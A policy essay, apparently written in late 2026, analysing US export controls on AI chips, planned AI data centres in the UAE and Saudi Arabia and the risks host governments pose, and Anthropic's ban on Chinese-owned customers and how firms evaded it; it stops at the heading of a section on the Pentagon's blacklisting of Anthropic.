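US law already applies a political test to exports of police equipment. Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act bars officials from licensing crime-control equipment for a country whose government engages in a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, unless the president certifies that extraordinary circumstances justify it. Congress also suspended sales of such equipment to China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

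Other rules depend on the particular buyer or use. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has considered human rights when it reviews licence applications for almost any controlled item. In 2019, it restricted exports to the Chinese surveillance companies Hikvision and SenseTime over abuses in Xinjiang. A 2021 European Union regulation lets national authorities require a licence for surveillance tools that a buyer may use for internal repression.

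The government could probably apply a similar test to AI chips without a new statute, because the Export Control Reform Act lists protecting human rights and promoting democracy among its purposes. The test would be harder to apply to chips because they have so many uses. An official can guess what a police force will do with fingerprint scanners, but the same data centre can forecast the weather and match faces. A licence would therefore need conditions on use, and someone would have to keep checking for years that they were met.

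A test of conduct would also miss part of what matters for hosting, because it covers only what a government has already done. Executive constraint affects what a government could do later. A ruler with a clean record and no independent courts would pass the test, even though nobody could stop him or his successor from misusing a data centre ten years later. Past conduct may be enough to judge a single sale of cameras, but for a large cluster of chips officials would need to consider both conduct and constraint.

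The test would also give the president a good deal of power, because Commerce decides on licences together with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, all of which answer to him. He could excuse a friendly monarchy and fail a democracy that had opposed him, and a court would be unlikely to intervene. Congress could limit this power by requiring published findings for each country and a vote to override them. An outside index would be harder to manipulate, but officials would have to accept its time lag and margins of error. The most workable version is probably a narrow one, in which licences forbid specified kinds of surveillance and inspectors can examine the customer list.

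### Objections, and the decision not to enforce the rule

The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier, although the EU is a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. The Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

American companies were divided over the rule. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that several prominent firms thought it would hold back American business without solving the security problem, while other AI companies supported it. Nvidia and Microsoft criticized the rule, and Anthropic supported it. Microsoft mainly objected that the rule would weaken foreign customers' confidence in American supply. A Polish or Indian customer who cannot be sure of getting American chips in three years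 has a reason to look for a Chinese supplier now.

The Biden administration defended the rule by arguing that controls aimed only at China could be evaded. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries not subject to the controls, and considered the risk of diversion even greater for model weights. It also argued that the caps left middle-tier countries enough computing power for any model short of the frontier. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

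This is a good reason to monitor where large shipments go, but a much weaker reason to give Poland the same cap as Vietnam. The defenders never identified anything Poland had done wrong.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". But the regulations remained unchanged, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted soon afterwards. For eighteen months, exporters relied on a press release for assurance that officials would not enforce the written law. This suited most of them, but it also showed how easily the executive can change the terms on which other countries get chips.

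### The rules that replaced it

Older controls, which stayed in force throughout, required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere with a parent in China or another embargoed country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Outside those limits, the Trump administration moved from rationing chips to promoting American AI exports. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* reports that the Commerce Department launched a programme in October 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad. The administration also negotiated terms with individual governments, notably in the Gulf.

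The formal replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it removed the worldwide licence requirement, the special status for approved data centres and the control on model weights. It added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The stated reason is again diversion, as the US government considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be passed on to others. Brazil was included even though it holds elections. American companies building in the five countries are exempt if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

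The larger change is that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will rent more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to a company from China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the requirement can apply to chips a data centre already has, if it later rents them to such a customer. Operators must therefore find out who owns their customers. Officials could use much the same checks to enforce a human rights condition, although it is harder to find out what customers do with the chips than who owns them.

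It is unclear whether the bureau had the authority to do this. It had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill in Congress that would have extended them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the bureau thought it needed the new statute, and finds signs of a split within the government. If the bureau's earlier advice was correct, this is executive overreach, even though the House had voted overwhelmingly for the same policy.

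### Selling the H200 to China

The administration had relaxed its rules for China itself ten months earlier. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put the policy into law. Officials began to judge each application to export chips of this class to China and Macau on its merits, rather than presuming they would refuse it.

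The conditions in the Federal Register text mostly protect American buyers. For any chip, the maker may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume it ships to US customers, and the exports may not take manufacturing capacity away from American orders. The buyer must also screen its customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely, and existing bans on military uses still apply.

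If Nvidia shipped a hypothetical 400,000 H200s to American customers, the volume limit would allow up to 200,000 to go to China. That is about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Switzerland under ordinary licences over three years.

Supporters of the sales hope to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny Huawei some of its customers. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's argument for a long American lead should oppose the sales. Neither side's case requires officials to consider how the Chinese government treats its own citizens, and neither do the published conditions on volume and supply.

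## Building large AI data centres in the Gulf monarchies

In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip imports by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). That same week, Trump toured the Gulf and announced AI partnerships with both countries. Their governments negotiated directly with Washington instead of facing the caps, and they now plan some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States. Courts and legislatures barely restrain the ruler in either country, so anyone who builds there has to rely on other safeguards.

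### What the two countries are building

The main Emirati project is a campus near Abu Dhabi that could use up to 5 gigawatts (GW) of power. The AI company G42 leads it. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42. He is the country's national security adviser and its president's brother. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*, G42 pays for the cluster, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

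Saudi Arabia launched its own company, Humain, in May 2025. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns it and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

| | Abu Dhabi | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main company | G42 | Humain |
| Planned power | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 |
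| Progress by autumn 2026 | First 200 megawatts (MW) due in 2026; later phases only on paper | Some Nvidia and AMD systems running; 100 MW under construction at Neom |
| Chips approved in November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| US terms since July 2026 | No licence for government agencies and ten named companies | Licence required |

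It is hard to tell how much of Stargate UAE has been built. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 MW are almost finished, and quotes an executive at a state-owned AI company who said work there never stopped. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called the progress unclear. In June, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) expected the first phase to be complete by the end of September, so the schedule has probably slipped.

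Humain is further from its targets. By September it was running an Nvidia-based cloud service for government and business customers, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. It wants 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, but its latest Nvidia order covers at most 84 MW. Its site at Neom will not start supplying customers until the last quarter of 2027, as EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports.

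The same order gives a rough way to convert chips into power. Humain expects about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips to use 14 MW, or 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 similar chips would need about 80 MW, less than half of Stargate's first 200 MW. The 2025 agreement with the UAE allowed far more imports, up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, enough to fill more than 1 GW of additional data centre capacity each year.

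In July 2026 the United States removed most of its remaining limits on exporting advanced AI chips to the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, receive the chips there without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same exemption, but it ends on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise.

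### Why American companies want to build there

One attraction of the Gulf is how quickly it can supply electricity. The National reports that projects totalling about 2,300 GW are waiting for a grid connection in the United States. In the UAE, state companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. They are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres, as well as a solar and battery project meant to supply another 1 GW day and night from 2027. Part of this speed comes from the concentration of political power that worries critics, because few people in Abu Dhabi are in a position to object to a new power station.

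The Gulf states also have a lot of money to invest. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing joining a new $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

Supporters of the projects also want to keep Chinese suppliers out. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that such deals encourage emerging markets to choose American technology and security standards over Chinese ones. But the break is incomplete. Abu Dhabi funds such as Mubadala still invest in China, and Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how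 much of its* (2026). The threat that a refused buyer will turn to China is also weaker for projects this large, because Huawei could hardly fill a 5 GW campus if it produces as little computing power as Anthropic's policy paper claims. Washington could therefore probably have asked for more in return.

The best argument for building data centres in the Gulf monarchies is that their rulers depend on the United States for defence and would lose far more than a data centre if they betrayed it. The US government reasons in much the same way. In its July rule, it justifies the UAE's new status by citing the country's military cooperation against Iran, its trade and investment, and its export controls, but does not mention the UAE's courts or its treatment of its citizens.

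The history of Gulf oil partly supports this argument. American companies once owned Saudi Arabia's main oil producer, Aramco, and the Saudi government bought them out in stages between 1973 and 1980 instead of seizing it. But a Gulf ruler may respect American property and still withhold supply for political reasons. Saudi Arabia joined the embargo that cut off oil to the United States for five months from October 1973, over American support for Israel.

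### What a ruler could do with the sites

In most countries, a government that wanted to misuse a data centre would have to overcome resistance from its owner. In Abu Dhabi, however, the national security adviser controls the owner, and in Saudi Arabia the crown prince heads the government and chairs the AI company Humain. An employee who objected to an order could not expect protection from a court or a newspaper. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both score below 0.1 on V-Dem's main democracy index.

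Both governments also have a record of spying on critics. In 2018, an Emirati court sentenced the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over his social media posts. In 2021, three former US intelligence and military operatives agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges over hacking for an Emirati company. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee who had passed on users' private information of acting as a Saudi agent. The Twitter case is a reason not to rely too much on American operators, because a foreign government can recruit their employees.

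A host government could misuse AI models without seizing anything. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. Most agencies will presumably use them for ordinary work such as tax and health records, but the security services could use the same models to read messages and track dissidents. OpenAI could forbid this in its terms of use, but it would then have to enforce them against the government that hosts its data centre.

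A ruler could also use the sites as leverage over the companies that depend on them. A threat to close a 200 MW site would be a nuisance to OpenAI, but a threat to close the whole 5 GW campus would be much more serious if it were built and the company had nowhere else to run its services. The danger therefore depends on how much spare capacity developers keep elsewhere. Weight theft, however, is a risk even at one small site, because a single copy is enough.

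### What the safeguards depend on

Operator control is probably the most useful safeguard. If OpenAI and Oracle run the machines, they decide which models to load, and with some warning they can delete the weights before anyone seizes them. But their staff need Emirati visas, and the Emirati police can enter the data centre. OpenAI may also be reluctant to confront Abu Dhabi while seeking money there. In Saudi Arabia, the operator varies by site. Amazon is due to manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, while the infrastructure firm DataVolt will own and operate the Neom site.

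The US government has published little about its security conditions for chip exports to the Gulf. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued in November 2025, made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuing checks, but did not give the terms. The department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to stop smuggling. These measures mainly guard against chips reaching China, and do much less to stop the host government from misusing chips that stay in the country.

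The July rule weakened this protection further by exempting the Emirati armed forces and ministries from the licences that usually contain such conditions. They may now buy chips and run a data centre without an American operator, although general bans on certain users and uses still apply. The rule also adds crime-control items to the goods that approved Emirati bodies may be able to receive without an individual licence, unless another restriction applies.

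Emirati investment in the United States gives Washington leverage, because the US government could freeze it after a seizure in Abu Dhabi. In 2025 the UAE promised to help build AI infrastructure in the United States equivalent to its own. Its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, describes these investments as part of a long-term partnership (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis. The investments can also give the UAE leverage, since an American president may hesitate to punish a government whose US investments are valued in the July rule at over $1 trillion.

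The expiry date for G42 and Core42's status also creates pressure. To keep that status without a new application, they must "become U.S. companies" by April 2027, but the rule does not define that phrase. Registering in the US would put their directors more firmly under US law, but their buildings and guards would still be in Abu Dhabi.

Contracts are the only one of these safeguards that depends much on the host's courts. An American company can write foreign arbitration into its contract and collect damages from Emirati assets abroad, but it would still need Emirati officials' cooperation to regain access to the data centre or recover a hard drive. Estonia keeps copies of government databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. An American developer could ask Abu Dhabi for similar immunity, but no independent court could enforce the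 ruler's promise.

Everything else depends on American pressure. After a seizure, the United States could stop supplying new chips, spare parts and software updates, and could freeze Emirati assets. The seized chips would still work, perhaps for several years, and nobody could recover copied weights. The threat of these measures is therefore more useful for preventing a seizure than for undoing one, and it works only if the ruler believes that the American president would carry it out.

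### The Trump family's Emirati investors

The president's own interests therefore matter. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company that press reports have tied to Sheikh Tahnoun, bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the deal influenced the chip approvals. EnterpriseAM reports that they promised before the November 2026 midterm elections to investigate if they won control of Congress.

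Trump has said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handle the business. World Liberty has said Trump had no part in the transaction and that it had nothing to do with chips. The public evidence does not show an exchange of favours. The approvals fit the administration's general policy of promoting American AI exports, and Joe Biden had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024.

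The investment would be a problem even if the denials are completely true, because the safeguards depend on the president punishing the Emirati leadership for breaking the terms, and his family would have money at stake in that decision. At present, the Commerce Secretary can approve another Emirati company after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Congress could require a vote before chip rules are relaxed for a country.

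### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. In a 2025 message to staff obtained by WIRED, he said that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar even though this would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he estimated the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

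Amodei also distinguished between taking Gulf money and building AI infrastructure in the region, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. The distinction is sensible because a host government can copy the weights or switch off the machines, while a shareholder with a small stake can do neither. Investment poses a slower risk, since a company that expects to need another investment has a reason not to offend the investor.

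Anthropic went on to accept Gulf investment, with MGX among the lead investors in its $30 billion funding round of February 2026. The Intercept (2026) contrasted Abu Dhabi's two investments that year with the company's warnings about authoritarian governments. It is unclear how much influence this gives Gulf investors. None holds a 5 percent stake, the level at which Anthropic would have to disclose the holding in the documents for its planned share listing. The listing should also make the company less dependent on any one source of money. Amodei's decision still shows how competition can weaken a developer's principles, since he argued that Anthropic would fall behind if it refused the money.

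### Iran's attacks on data centres

For most of 2025, debate about the data centres focused on what Gulf rulers might do with them. The war that began in February 2026 added the risk that someone else would destroy them. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went offline. It cites the Uptime Institute, which described the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones.

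Stargate UAE may be a more tempting target. In April, Iran's armed forces named it in a video that included a map of its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if fighting resumed.

The Emirati government is reconsidering the design, according to six people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters. Four of them expected the single campus to become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, drone interceptors and backup cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and the first phase is going ahead. Each extra site would need its own power connection, cooling and protection, which would reduce the Gulf's cost advantage.

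Close military ties with Washington make an Emirati betrayal less likely, but they also gave Iran a reason to attack. The risk of bombing has little to do with how a country is governed, since a democracy in the same place with the same American bases would face it too. The war is therefore a good reason to keep spare capacity outside the Gulf, but it is weak evidence about how far to trust Gulf rulers.

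### Whether a site trains models or only runs them

One possible compromise is to train models in the developer's home country and only run them in the Gulf. The weights could still be stolen, because the site would need a full copy of them. A host government that seized the weights and chips could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Encryption can make copying harder, but relying on it is risky against a government that can keep the hardware for months.

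The compromise is better at limiting what else the host gains. A training site also holds the developer's code, data and unfinished models, and some of its staff know how to build the next model. Losing the site could delay a new model by months. A company that only runs a model in the Gulf can move its users to another site if it has spare chips and has kept copies of their data elsewhere. It can also keep its newest model at home and run an older one there, though customers who pay for the best model may not accept this.

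For surveillance, running models is a greater concern than training them. A government that wants to sort through millions of messages needs a capable model and enough chips to run it every day, but has little need to train a new one. A rule against training would not prevent this, so a licence would also have to restrict customers and uses.

Such a rule would also be difficult to enforce, since the same chips can do both jobs. Large training runs work best when chips are close together, so dispersing the Abu Dhabi campus may make it less suitable for them. But developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt many tasks and rewarding its successes. Most of that work is running the model, which is easier to spread across several sites.

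Some of the Saudi projects include training from the start. Humain and xAI plan a site of more than 500 MW to train and run xAI's Grok model, according to the Arabic-language أموال's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, and Amazon's zone in Riyadh is also meant for both. Stargate UAE's partners have mostly talked about serving government agencies, businesses and nearby markets. But its first 200 MW could power about 86,000 chips at the power per chip implied by Humain's order, which is enough to train a large model if its operators decide to.

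## Anthropic's ban on customers owned by Chinese companies

Until September 2025, American AI companies mostly decided who could buy API access based on where the customer was. Anthropic's terms for Google Cloud customers (2024) allowed them to use its models only in countries Anthropic supported. A Chinese company could meet that condition by signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Anthropic changed its policy on 4 September 2025 with a notice, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now refuses any organisation controlled through ownership from a country where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever that organisation operates. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies with headquarters in those countries. An indirect stake is one held through another company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled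 firms amid AI security concerns* reports that Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, told AFP that no major American AI company had publicly imposed such a ban before.

Anthropic says it imposed the ban because authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It argues that this pressure is hard to resist wherever a subsidiary is based and whatever its staff want. It fears that Chinese-owned customers will build products that end up serving the Chinese military or train rival models on Claude's answers. The ban also follows from its view that democracies should lead in AI.

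Anthropic's list of supported countries includes some dictatorships and excludes others. In April 2026, *Where can I access Claude?* left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Laos and Turkmenistan.

Anthropic reworded its policy with effect from 12 November 2026, and calls the new text a clarification. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) lists three groups who may not use Claude:

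- people who are physically in an unsupported country
- companies registered in one, along with their employees anywhere in the world
- companies in which people or organisations from such countries hold a controlling stake, directly or indirectly

### The ownership test in a chain of companies

Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 80 percent of a software firm in Singapore. One way to measure the parent's stake in the software firm is to multiply:

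0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48

The parent would receive 48 percent of any profits the firm paid out, which is below Anthropic's threshold. The other way is to look for a majority at each step. The parent can outvote the other owners of the holding company, which can outvote the other owners of the Singapore firm, so the parent controls both. The US Treasury counts ownership this way when it enforces sanctions. If a sanctioned person owns half of one company, and that company owns half of another, the Treasury blocks both, even though the person's share of the second is 25 percent.

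Anthropic's 2025 notice does not specify how to calculate ownership. But the 50 percent threshold is only one example of a broader rule about control, so the Singapore firm is almost certainly excluded whichever calculation is used. If the holding company has its headquarters in Shanghai, no multiplication is needed, because it owns 80 percent of the firm directly.

Looking for a majority at each step also fits Anthropic's reasoning better, because an official in Beijing who wants something from the Singapore firm needs a parent company that can give it orders, whatever the parent's share of the profits. In a longer chain, the two methods can give very different results. Three successive stakes of 55 percent would give a parent control of the last company but only about 17 percent of its profits.

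The ban's reach is harder to determine when no single owner has a majority. Three unrelated Chinese investors with 20 percent each own 60 percent together, but they may never vote together. A fund with 30 percent may be able to veto the budget. The 2025 notice doesn't define control or specify whether to add such stakes together. Its threshold also mentions only companies, while the 2026 wording covers people who own a majority stake or have control, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The newer wording probably applies to a founder in Beijing who owns 15 percent of the shares but has most of the votes.

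In doubtful cases, the contract favours Anthropic. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to help verify their identity, and allow the company to suspend their access if it reasonably believes they are breaking the regional policy. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. A customer who objects must first try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days, and can then go to arbitration, in Dublin for most European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else. A start-up whose product runs on Claude might go out of business before the dispute is resolved.

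### Judging customers by location or by use

OpenAI still relies mainly on location. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* warns that the company may block or suspend accounts that use its services from places not on the list. A developer can check location fairly easily from internet addresses and payment cards, though users can hide it with a virtual private network (VPN). But location is a poor guide to who controls a customer. Under OpenAI's rule, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can use its services, but a dissident in Beijing cannot. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI will also review outside services that give users direct access to its models, EconoTimes reports, but this is not an ownership test.

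A developer can also judge customers by what they do with the service. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The rest of the ministry remained a customer. Because Microsoft based its decision on how the service was used, it did not have to decide whether Israel was democratic enough or what its government could compel anyone to do.

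Such a test can also take effect late, as it did here. The Guardian traced the surveillance system back to 2022, but Microsoft announced in May 2025 that a review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft does not read what customers store, so it depended on journalists and its own business records. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved its data elsewhere within days of the August article.

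An AI developer is better placed than a storage company to detect misuse, because every request passes through its servers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, including through cloud providers. Meduza reports that in November 2026 the company clarified its wording on surveillance and specified that nobody may use Claude to build guidance software for weapons. But many harmful requests look harmless. For example, an engineer fixing code for a military contractor in Chengdu may ask much the same questions as an engineer at a supermarket chain.

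The table shows how each test, applied alone, would treat four invented customers.

| Customer | Location | Ownership | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese bank, writing accounting software | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Student in Beijing, doing homework on a personal account | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Saudi police unit in Riyadh, tracking dissidents | Allowed | Allowed | Refused, if the developer finds out |
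| Chinese engineer at a Danish-owned firm in Copenhagen, testing software | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic uses all three tests, so it would refuse the first three customers. Only the use test would exclude the Saudi police, who are probably the most dangerous of the four.

### Whether American companies would fail the same test

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Chinese government denies that it asks companies to collect data abroad in breach of local law, and some legal scholars think Western readers exaggerate the duty, which is vaguely worded. But a Chinese company that thinks a demand goes too far cannot challenge it in an independent court. Anthropic's argument is therefore plausible for China, whatever the law's exact meaning.

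The argument that a government can compel companies to cooperate would also exclude several countries that Anthropic serves. A 2018 Vietnamese law requires online services to give user data to the police on request. Saudi Arabia scores about as low as China on V-Dem's main index, and a Saudi company could hardly refuse an order from the crown prince. Anthropic's notice also describes China as an adversarial nation and cites the strategic interests of the United States and its allies. Those interests explain the list better than compelled cooperation does. An American company may reasonably care about them, but it is then judging a government's alliances as well as its institutions, much as Washington did in the Gulf.

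Besides the CLOUD Act, other American laws also give the government strong powers to compel disclosure. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies order American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners overseas. A court approves the general procedures each year, but not each target. The FBI can also demand some customer records without a judge's approval, and can often forbid the company to tell the customer. If such powers are enough to disqualify a country's companies, other countries would be justified in barring American companies.

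The best reply is that American companies can challenge their government in court. In 2016, Apple publicly opposed a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. Microsoft won an appeal the same year against a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, though Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which gave the government the power it had lacked. Yahoo lost its challenge to surveillance orders before a secret court in 2008, and complied after the government had sought a fine of $250,000 a day. The companies' record is mixed, but their ability to resist is still a real difference from China. That difference concerns constraints on the executive, however, while Anthropic's notice discusses only legal powers.

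Foreigners benefit less from that constraint than Americans do. In July 2020, the European Union's highest court ruled that American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection and no adequate way to seek redress. The court struck down an arrangement that thousands of companies relied on to send personal data to the United States, and the EU did not approve the current replacement until 2023. American companies have therefore already faced something like a foreign restricted list, and the EU now plans to rate cloud and AI suppliers by how much foreign control they are under.

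Compelled disclosure is also more worrying with a supplier than with a customer. A Chinese-owned customer can hand over Claude's answers and whatever it has built with them, but an American supplier may hold everything its customers have typed. Anthropic reserves the right to disclose customers' content when a law or court order requires it, and promises to notify them unless the law forbids that. European customers sign with an Irish company, Anthropic Ireland. But if Beijing can compel a Chinese company's subsidiary to disclose data even when it is based in Singapore, Washington can do the same to an American company's subsidiary in Ireland. A cautious German hospital could therefore reject Anthropic as a supplier for the same reason Anthropic rejects Chinese-owned customers.

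### Evasion, ordinary users and Anthropic's motives

Some of China's largest technology companies soon got round the ban. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises a Financial Times investigation from the summer of 2026. The payments company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs. Other companies got access to Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's. None of this reportedly broke American or Chinese law, so Anthropic has to enforce the ban by itself.

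*Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reported that Anthropic was doing more to detect banned users. Anthropic looks for clues such as the time zone on a user's computer, and it targets "transfer stations", which relay requests through accounts abroad. It may also ask for a government ID and a selfie.

The ban has not stopped distillation, the use that Anthropic fears most. The company told US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had run a large distillation campaign in June 2026, with thousands of fake accounts and tens of millions of interactions, The Free Press Journal reports. Anthropic's 2024 terms already forbade all customers to train competing models on Claude, so the ownership rule mainly adds the power to close an account without proving misuse. That is useful against a company like Ant, but it does little against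 determined distillers, who lie about who they are and open more accounts. Honest Chinese-owned businesses, meanwhile, lose their access.

Critics also object that the ban harms ordinary staff and founders. Someone in Berlin who works for a Russian company may not use Claude, even for personal purposes. Anthropic's reasoning that a state could compel the employer can justify blocking a work account, but it is a weak reason to stop the same person practising French at home. Nationality alone is not supposed to matter. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) explains that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may still use the service. How the policy treats a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns a start-up there is less clear.

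Enforcement looks erratic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one paying user who passed an identity check with a Chinese passport and later lost access. Another passed on 31 October, faced a second review on 12 November and had the account closed. Others kept their accounts after similar checks. These are users' own reports, and the closures may have had other causes, such as signs of access from China. By 12 November, Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or closures, so outsiders cannot tell how often it makes mistakes. Users can appeal, but Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* tells them to log in with the banned account to reach the form.

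Anthropic also has commercial reasons for the ban, since it makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its models. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* reports that the company linked the 2026 tightening to its planned share listing, and that it wants to remove customers who break its regional policy before then. But an executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the ban would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If that meant annual revenue, a loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent of the roughly $5 billion a year Anthropic was then earning. Cook expected the immediate effect to be modest, because Chinese groups were already choosing domestic models. The cost makes it unlikely that the ban was only a publicity exercise, though Anthropic could have acted on principle and still benefited.

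Cook also predicted that people would ask whether other developers should follow Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier developer that refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies outside China, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary that lost access to Claude could presumably switch to another American model immediately.

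## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and the limits of court protection

American companies can take their government to court, which is one reason to trust them more than Chinese ones. Anthropic did so in March 2026, after the Pentagon barred it from defence work for refusing to allow two uses of its Claude models. It won in California and lost in Washington, because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. In late November 2026, the Pentagon was still enforcing one of its two designations of the company as a supply-chain risk.

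### The two uses Anthropic refused

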